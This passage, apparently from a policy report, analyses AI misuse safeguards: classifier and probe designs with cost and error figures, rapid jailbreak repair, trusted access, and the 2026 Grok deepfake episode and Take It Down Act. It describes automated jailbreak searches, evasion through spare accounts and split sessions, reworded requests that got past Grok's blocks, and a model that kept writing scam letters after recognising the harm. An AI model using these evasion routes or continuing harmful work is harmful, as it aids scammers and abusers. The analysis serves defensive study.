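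The government's statements don't single out the classifier. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter lifting the order, which cites an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the repair and the promises each contributed to the decision.

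The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, longer than the two weeks Fortune reported. Anthropic hasn't published how long it took to retrain the classifier. If its 2025 figures still hold, training and testing would have taken no more than an afternoon, and most of the 19 days would have gone on reviewing the evidence and reaching agreement.

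An agreed way to judge severity might have shortened this. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other government agencies reviewed the order, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress it didn't need such a review. CNAS wants a permanent process in which the government reproduces each reported jailbreak, compares it with what other models allow, and matches its response to the danger.

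Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale with its partners for rating jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the disputed jailbreak would presumably get that level, which would favor the company. But developers need a rule like this, because treating every jailbreak as an emergency would force them to suspend their models constantly.

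### When attackers repair their tools automatically

Security companies have long fought malware by obtaining a sample, writing a signature that recognises it and sending the signature to their customers. Each new signature forces attackers to rebuild their tools, which used to take skilled people time and money.

In September 2026 Anthropic described an espionage operation that had automated the rebuilding of detected malware. The group, which Anthropic's evidence links to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, changed the malware and retested it until it went undetected. People mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past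 new detections faster than defenders produce them. It doesn't report how long the rebuilds took, so the case shows that attackers can automate this process but not that they can outpace defenders.

Jailbreaking is becoming automated too. Anthropic reports that American and British government testers built a system that gradually improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Developers run similar searches against their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for the company's browser agent, intended to find and patch flaws before attackers use them.

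Automation on both sides changes how fast a repair needs to be. If a new jailbreak takes 20 days to appear after each repair and the developer needs five days to block it, the safeguard can be bypassed 20 percent of the time. If attackers cut their 20 days to one, that rises to 83 percent, and the developer must block each jailbreak within six hours to get back to 20 percent. Anthropic's published times for training and testing a classifier would meet that limit, but taking days to deploy it would not. Attackers can bypass the safeguard for even more of the time if they keep a second jailbreak in reserve, much as Alibaba's operators kept a spare pool of accounts.

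But the developer of a hosted model has an advantage that antivirus companies lack. A malware author can buy a security product and test against it in private for as long as they need. An attacker testing a jailbreak against a hosted classifier has to send requests to the developer, and each failure may raise a warning, as AISI's did. Attackers can reduce this advantage by spreading their failures across cheap replacement accounts.

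### What repair can replace

Peng and colleagues present rapid response as an "alternative paradigm" to building a system that resists every jailbreak. It is a persuasive alternative to that goal, because nobody has built such a system and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible. A developer that can repair quickly has a better case for releasing a model whose safeguards will sometimes fail.

But the experiment doesn't support giving up safeguards. Peng and colleagues repaired a program that blocks requests before the model answers. Without that program and the model's training to refuse, anyone could have asked openly, and there would have been no jailbreaks to learn from. Like staydown in copyright, repair maintains prevention but can't replace it.

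Whether repair can keep up with attackers also depends on the strength of the original safeguard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that the weakest safeguard tested cost $24 to defeat, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the tests, with no universal jailbreak found for less than an estimated $14,000. If a new jailbreak costs only $24, attackers could replace a blocked one almost as soon as the developer repaired the classifier.

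Much misuse needs no jailbreak. The dating scammer's requests for letters and the hackers' requests for small programming jobs looked ordinary, so there was no failed safeguard to repair. The developer has to rely on monitoring and bans against these offenders.

Repair also comes too late to stop an attacker who already has the answer they wanted. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may not be enough when a single output can do substantial harm. They expect it to work better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or when people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. In the second case, the developer may notice the jailbreak before it does harm. With an open-weight model, even an early warning would help little, because the developer can repair the next version but not the copies people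 have already downloaded.

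## What blocking by the model stops and what it lets through

The repairs described in the last section were all made to systems that block a harmful answer before it reaches the user. These systems don't rely on the user's identity, so they work as well against someone with a stolen key or a banned offender with a new account as against anyone else. But they have to judge a request mostly by its content, which often looks innocent.

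### Classifiers and probes

Refusal training changes the model itself, so it adds no computation to each answer. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) consider current training methods too easy to defeat, which is why developers add separate detectors.

A safeguard classifier is usually a smaller language model. Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed, generates artificial conversations that illustrate the rules, and trains the classifier on them to tell harmful content from allowed content. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked requests and answers separately. It added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage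 points, or about 19 more refusals.

Testers then found ways to disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a single classifier read the question and answer together and keep checking as the model wrote. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so they looked for a less compute-intensive check to run first.

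They chose a probe. As a language model reads and writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe uses these activations, $x$, to estimate the probability that the text is harmful:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Training on labelled conversations sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Averaging over recent tokens keeps one odd word from raising an alarm. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

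In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores, weighting them almost equally. The table compares four designs for guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

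| Design | Computing cost relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks per million test prompts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

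The reduction in computing is large and well measured. If the first design still adds about 24 percent to the computing needed to run a model, the last one adds less than 1 percent. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the result in the last row is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. The refusal rate of one request in 2,000 is low, and it includes any correct refusals.

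Even a jailbreak that gets past the classifier may make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4 with a test of advanced science questions. The model's score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one and 49 percent under the other. They warn that attackers can probably find others that lower the score less.

### Hacking is harder to recognise than weapons

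Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect hacking requests to Google's Gemini models, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses. These requests are hard to identify because attackers, security staff and ordinary programmers ask for similar things. The table compares how often their selected probe was wrong with how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, was wrong when doing the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost.

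| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that emerge over several messages | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model has disguised as part of a story | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

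A false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent would interrupt 7,000 of every million programming requests, 14 times the proportion that Anthropic's weapons system refused. When the probe passed the 8 percent of prompts it was least sure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than that of either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap.

Probes can also fail badly on material unlike their training data. An older design missed 88 percent of test attacks in very long prompts, while the probe the researchers selected missed 3 percent. The new designs helped little against attackers who adapt.

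### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable Claude model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest ones. An honest user whose request is blocked therefore still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

That made it easier for Anthropic to block very broadly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including ones that were very likely harmless, rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut these interruptions by about 85 percent, mostly for questions about health and school-level biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still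 went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug research.

The hacking safeguards also became less restrictive. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 percent fewer interruptions per programming session than with Fable 5, partly because the new model is allowed to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic bases the strictness of each model's safeguards partly on how capable the model is. The less capable Opus 5 should interrupt users about 85 percent less often than Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek.

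Comparing benchmark scores for Fable and the less guarded Mythos gives a rough idea of how much the blocking interferes with legitimate work. On one programming benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of under one point between the 5.2 versions on a science benchmark. These averages don't show how much the effect varies between users. A biologist or a security tester may be unable to use the model for most of a day's work, while a lawyer may never notice the safeguards.

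### Offenders who met a block

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two cases in which blocking visibly changed what people did. The first involves Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, which was training a model on other models' answers, a practice called distillation. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models. Its researchers turned public lists of software flaws into practice challenges and collected the models' solutions. They tried Fable first, but its safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic says the employees chose these specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker.

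The blocking protected Fable, but Zhipu may have lost little, because it took the solutions from the other company's top model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

In the other case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic offers no service was planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can give early warning of a natural pandemic, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a newer model could have given. Detection took weeks here too, but the delay mattered less because the researcher had only weak models.

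Anthropic also found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos in the operations its report describes. This evidence is limited because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the public could use Fable for only about two months of that period. Hackers may also have used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

### When a weaker model is not much weaker

How much blocking achieves in such cases depends on what the offender can use instead. Let $s$ be the harm someone could do with the guarded model, $w$ the harm they could do with the best model that will help them, and $b$ the share of their attempts that the safeguard blocks. If everyone who meets a block switches to that other model,

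$$\text{harm prevented} = b \times (s - w)$$

Suppose a model would allow 100 units of harm without its safeguard, the alternative available to blocked users would allow 20, and the safeguard blocks 95 percent of attempts. Blocking then prevents 76 units, which is 95 percent of the difference. If another company releases an unguarded model that allows 90 units, the same safeguard prevents only 9.5. The bird-flu researcher's case resembled the first example, and Zhipu's was probably closer to the second.

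So the benefit lasts only as long as no equally capable model, including the developer's own, is available without the block. As Anthropic retires old models, the weakest one it still offers is more capable than the last, and needs stricter safeguards to keep $w$ low.

Anthropic's research found that distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's answers, can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the answers concern either subject. The new model doesn't inherit the stronger model's safeguards, so blocking hacking questions gives incomplete protection against someone who can collect millions of answers about ordinary programming.

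### Requests that passed

The classifier let the work through in three of Anthropic's five biology cases. In one, a reseller's customer worked on the poxvirus grant application with Opus 5, a much stronger model than the bird-flu researcher had. The plan was to identify genes that help the virus escape the immune system and to show that deleting one makes the virus less dangerous. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen its ability to escape the immune system.

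The other two cases concerned toxins. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom molecules and build software that optimised them. The stated goal was new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules act on targets that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Some toxins do have medical uses. Doctors now treat migraine by injecting tiny amounts of botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon.

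Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed in the toxin cases. It was meant to stop novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and the researchers were experts working on new compounds. The company eventually banned them for using Claude from an unsupported country, grounds that would not have applied in a supported one. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer advanced biology.

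Outside biology, partial blocking slowed some people without stopping them. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that ran without Claude.

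A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for even more ordinary things, such as price enquiries, tender documents and supplier lists. The goods were likely for Russian government and defence customers. Any of these requests could have come from an honest importer, but the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way round European export controls.

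### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that such failures are unavoidable. Their first example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is near and a document needs attention. The harm lies in the attachment or linked page, which the model has no access to, and the text itself contains nothing malicious. To refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including the marketing emails that many businesses want.

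They extend the argument to propaganda and weapons. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context later. They cite research that found true but misleading posts had fifty times as much effect on vaccine hesitancy as false ones. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is general biology, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. They conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use the output, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous links.

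Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is much easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into the model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from an account and at the attack itself. The procurement case fits this view, since the briefings revealed the purpose of the price enquiries. The monitoring tests described earlier also fit it, since monitors caught more when they read the whole conversation.

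They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that intervening at the model sometimes makes sense and intervening further along sometimes does, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how many requests are dangerous in nearly any context.

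The biology cases suggest that the exception is wider than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed. A plan to make a virus spread better is worrying no matter who submits it. Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya application before anyone had investigated the users behind it, and the bird-flu case shows the same advantage. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could also argue that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. That argument is less reassuring now that Anthropic has found that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks.

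Their argument is stronger for fraud and procurement, though missing context doesn't explain every failure. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled from the Chinese dating studio, including some with users who were seriously ill or in distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character. Better refusal training might have helped there, but it would not have helped in the many conversations where nothing revealed the deception.

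Downstream defences can also be weak. The same studio's apps changed their appearance while Apple and Google reviewed them, and browser warnings missed most of the phishing links in the study described earlier. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary on the five cases, points to gaps in the screening of DNA orders and in US rules on risky research. Screening orders would also do little about a laboratory that already has the virus, as the bird-flu researcher's group probably did.

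### The price of each mistake

When a model wrongly refuses a request, an honest user loses one answer, or gets a worse one if a weaker model takes over. A user who is wrongly banned loses the account and perhaps weeks of work. A harmful request that the model misses may do almost no harm or a great deal. These differences determine how sure a developer should be before it acts.

Suppose a request has probability $p$ of being harmful. Acting on it prevents harm $h$ if it is harmful and imposes a cost $c$ on the user if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when $p \times h$ exceeds $(1-p) \times c$, which means when

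$$p > \frac{c}{c + h}$$

In an invented example, refusing an honest user costs that user $1, and writing a letter for a scammer causes $50 of harm. The developer should then refuse when the chance that the user is a scammer is above 2 percent. Banning an honest user costs $500 and banning a real scammer prevents $2,000 of losses, so the developer should ban only when that chance is above 20 percent.

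In the earlier example of love letters, one user in 10,000 was a scammer, and each request doubled the odds that a user was one. On those numbers, the developer should begin refusing at the eighth letter and ban the account at the twelfth. About 39 out of 40 people refused at the eighth letter are innocent, which is acceptable when they lose only a letter but would be indefensible if they were banned.

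Now suppose that a dangerous virology request does an expected $1 million of harm and that refusing a harmless one costs $1. The threshold for refusing falls to about a one-in-a-million chance that the request is dangerous, so the developer should block almost any question that touches on viruses, much as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. But nobody knows the harm, and a large enough guess justifies blocking anything. The $1 figure is also far too low if the lost answer would have led to a drug.

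Kramár and colleagues had to weigh these errors against each other to decide how sensitive their probe should be. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights apply to percentages, so their effect depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are attacks. Raising the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic by one percentage point then interrupts about 10,000 users, while raising the miss rate by one point lets through one more attack. Because the developer weights the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, it is treating one missed attack as equal to about 1,000 interruptions.

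### Trusted access

Trusted access lets a developer supply some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels for security work.

| Level | What it permits | Who can apply | Target for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
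| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but now longer |
| Specialized | The same for critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None, because the US government takes part |

Applicants verify their identity and describe their work, and testing firms must also supply evidence such as professional accreditation. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden at every level. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for life scientists, which gives them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons.

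Checking users once is much less intrusive than checking everybody, but it favours established institutions. At first, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A small testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, and individuals can't apply for the two higher levels.

A vetted account is also a better target for thieves than an ordinary one, because a key stolen from it would come with looser safeguards. For now, Anthropic requires members at the lowest level to replace their keys every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 that level will no longer accept long-lived keys. The higher levels already require customers to turn keys off.

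It is harder to screen out a legitimate scientist whose institution plans to misuse the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. They would have passed checks on their identity and qualifications. Approval therefore can't replace monitoring, so Anthropic keeps members' data by default to look for misuse after approving them.

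## Intimate deepfakes: removal on request against refusal to generate

Sexual deepfakes are the only kind of AI misuse for which both refusal to generate and removal on request have been tried on a large scale. In January 2026, the chatbot Grok began refusing to undress people in images, after it had publicly posted well over a million sexualised pictures. Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove intimate images, real or fabricated, within 48 hours of a request from the person shown.

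### From a photo to lasting harm

An intimate deepfake can cause harm before anyone but its maker sees it. Someone can take a photo from a school yearbook or social media page and use an app to produce a nude version within minutes. They may then keep it, use it for blackmail or post it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) treats creation, distribution and the threat of either as forms of the same abuse. Once the picture is posted, others copy it to more sites, often with the victim's name attached, which leads to harassment and stalking.

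Some of the harm continues after the picture is gone. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) reports that McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people about sexual abuse involving images, and documented ruptured social lives, isolation and what they call existential threat. Takedown applies only once a picture is public, so it offers no remedy while a blackmailer keeps the picture private.

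### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces that requirement.

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry users' own content, as National Law Review explains, and to some others that regularly publish such images. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* lists social media, messaging, image sharing and gaming among the covered services. A valid request has four parts, according to Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, one company's removal page:

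- a signature
- enough information to find the image, such as its web address
- a brief statement, in good faith, that the person did not consent to its publication
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and any "known identical copies" (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost it up to $53,088. The word "identical" limits the duty a good deal, since cropping the picture creates a different file. The time limit is also long for material that spreads within hours, and it starts only after the victim finds and reports the picture.

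Still, the Act gives victims federal backing for removal requests based on lack of consent, which they didn't have before. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported intimate images to X, some as nonconsensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual nudity within three weeks, but acted quickly on the copyright complaints. X could be sued for ignoring a copyright notice, and no comparable federal law then backed complaints about nonconsensual nudity.

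The FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, shortly before the deadline. It has since sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" services, which turn photos of clothed people into nudes. The FTC said these services appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. A removal law has limited effect here, because a nudify service could resolve that complaint by adding a request form and keep producing nudes.

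People can abuse the process to get lawful material removed. None of the four parts of a request proves that the sender is the person in the picture, or that the picture is intimate. The Act has no counter-notice like copyright's, and it protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so a platform has even less reason to refuse a doubtful request than a host has to refuse a doubtful copyright notice. Wrongly deleting a real nude does fairly little harm to the person who posted it, so the greater danger is false requests against news photographs, satire and other pictures that the Act was not meant to cover.

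An encrypted messaging service that cannot read its users' messages cannot search them for copies of a reported picture, and it sees the picture itself only if somebody sends it in. A duty to remove "known" copies may not require such a service to search. But then the duty does little about pictures shared in private messages, and a stricter reading would press the service to weaken its encryption for everyone.

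### Grok's nine days

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. A user on X can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok's public account to edit it, for example with "put her in a bikini", and Grok posts the edited picture in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues point out that making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. On X, one public reply replaced all four steps.

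Such requests increased through December 2025, and interest rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found in its policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that plain requests worked without a jailbreak.

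Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to identify images of women and one to judge sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000. AI Forensics collected another 20,000, mostly from before the surge.

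| Estimate by | Period | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million |

CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children, covers two more days, and counts any picture of a person in swimwear. None of the three groups could establish consent for each image, and some users, including Musk, asked for pictures of themselves. But AI Forensics found that 95 percent of the messages to Grok were replies to other people's posts.

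CCDH scaled up 101 images in its sample to reach its estimate of 23,338 for children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error, before allowing for mistakes in judging ages.

### What the restrictions changed

On 8–9 January, X first limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users. Verified users' share of the images rose from 22 percent to nearly all of them, according to AI Forensics. The number of images fell sharply, but anyone who paid could still use the tools to undress people in images. On 14 January, X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

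In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. If paying users kept posting at their old rate, the two changes together cut the number of such images by about 96 percent. The effect of the second restriction alone is harder to judge because most of the fall came before X announced it. X may have tightened the safeguards a few days early, or the people who stopped using the tool when X began charging for it may have been the ones who mostly requested bikini images.

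The restrictions had gaps. Conger and colleagues report that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither change covered Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations there and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. TechSpot reports that in Britain, where X said it was blocking such images to comply with the law, reporters with free accounts could still undress real women in photos.

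Some misuse on X continued for months. Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, about 50,000 of which produced an image they could examine. In 1,526 of these (3.05 percent), a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had made it. This figure doesn't show a fall from 53 or 65 percent, because the earlier studies counted every revealing image. Fontana and colleagues also have no sample from before the restrictions.

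The share may also be somewhat low, because the researchers had a person check only the conversations that a vision model flagged as suspicious. In a test on 200 conversations, the model appears to have missed one case among the 100 it had not flagged. If it missed cases at the same rate across all 47,000 unflagged conversations, the share would be about 4 percent, though a single case is weak evidence.

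Many of the requests that got through asked for small changes. About 15 percent asked to change the fabric, for instance to make it transparent, and 28 percent asked for a specific costume, typically by supplying a second photo of it. The wording of these requests can look innocent, but an image generator also has access to the photo and the result.

The researchers' detector suggests that a check before posting was feasible. It flagged 2,643 conversations, of which 1,526 were confirmed cases and 1,117 were false alarms. As a filter, it would have blocked the confirmed cases and about 2 percent of the other images. A filter can't determine whether the person in the photo agreed, but the user claimed to be that person in only 57 of the confirmed cases. Refusing all such edits would therefore have turned away few people with a good reason to ask.

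### Could removal have coped?

The number of images doesn't rule out removal on request. The 1.8 million images amount to 200,000 a day. If every woman shown had immediately filed a valid request, and each request had taken a reviewer two minutes, X would have needed about 830 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. Google handles many times more copyright reports each day, though both Google and the senders use software.

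The speed of generation is a bigger obstacle. CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok would have posted almost 550,000 more before the 48-hour deadline for the first removal request. Hash matching would not have recognised a new picture of the same woman, which a user could ask for within seconds.

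Most victims could not have requested removal immediately. A woman who posts her own photo may get a notification when Grok replies beneath it. But if a stranger or a former boyfriend posted the photo, she may not learn of the edited version until somebody tells her.

Banning users would have done more than removing single pictures, because a few people made many of the requests. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 cases, and nine of those users were responsible for a fifth of them. Permanently banning each user after their first case would have prevented at most 687 cases, or 45 percent. The true share could be higher, since the sample missed some earlier cases by the same people. Only a refusal could have stopped each user's first case.

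X's refusals were themselves a late reaction. The images were public and French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, so X did not have to detect anything hidden. Assuming Grok made the images at an even pace, blocking the edits that evening would have prevented about 1.2 million of the 1.8 million.

X had less reason to act quickly than a bank that wants a fake page taken down. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. According to AI Forensics, X also made money from the first restriction, because it sold the capability instead of removing it.

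xAI has also pursued users after the fact. It has begun suing people who, it alleges, evaded Grok's blocks to make sexual images, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after reports from X, as Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, describes. But lawsuits and arrests take far too long per offender to deal with pictures by the million.

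### Specialised apps and forums

Before Grok, most people who wanted intimate deepfakes used specialised apps and forums. DeepNude, an early undressing app, had more than 95,000 active users in 2019. Researchers found that it didn't work on photos of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. Ding and colleagues describe the nudify trade since then as a fast-growing business worth millions of dollars, and say another app soon replaces any that disappears.

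The main forum for face-swapped pornography has moved at least once. Reddit banned r/deepfakes, which had over 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018. The site MrDeepfakes opened within about a week and became the largest of its kind, with 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. It closed on 5 May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, though nobody has confirmed a connection.

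*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether the two events reduced deepfakes elsewhere by tracking three other forums until September 2025. It compares each deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the same forum's other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend before the events. The difference between them is the estimated effect.

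Posts rose above the estimate on all three forums. One forum's deepfake section gained 737 posts a week, and a second forum's section for AI-generated pictures gained 103. A 4chan board where people ask for sexual images gained about 3,300. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 percent were requests for a deepfake.

This is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that they caused the rise. The increase at the first forum began in March, before either event. MrDeepfakes also had fewer than 50,000 posts in seven years, about 130 a week, so its displaced users are unlikely to account for thousands of extra posts elsewhere. Better and cheaper image tools may explain much of the growth.

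The study also does not test removal on request. Platforms were not required to remove images until eight months after its data end, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that these forums were taking anything down. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make such images, concludes that acting at a single point probably won't be enough. It recommends stricter rules for the payment companies, file-sharing services and model-hosting sites that many forums share. This resembles the finding that blocking 53 pirate sites worked better than blocking one.

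### Laws against making the images

Because removal starts only after publication, some governments now target creation. Britain has made it a crime to create intimate deepfakes. A European directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who create them, but only if those people then make the images accessible to many others. AI Forensics wants that condition dropped because it excludes images that people keep to themselves or show to a few friends.

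Minnesota went further and put the duty on the companies behind the tools. Since 1 August 2026, its law has prohibited website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. The law passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with all but one vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

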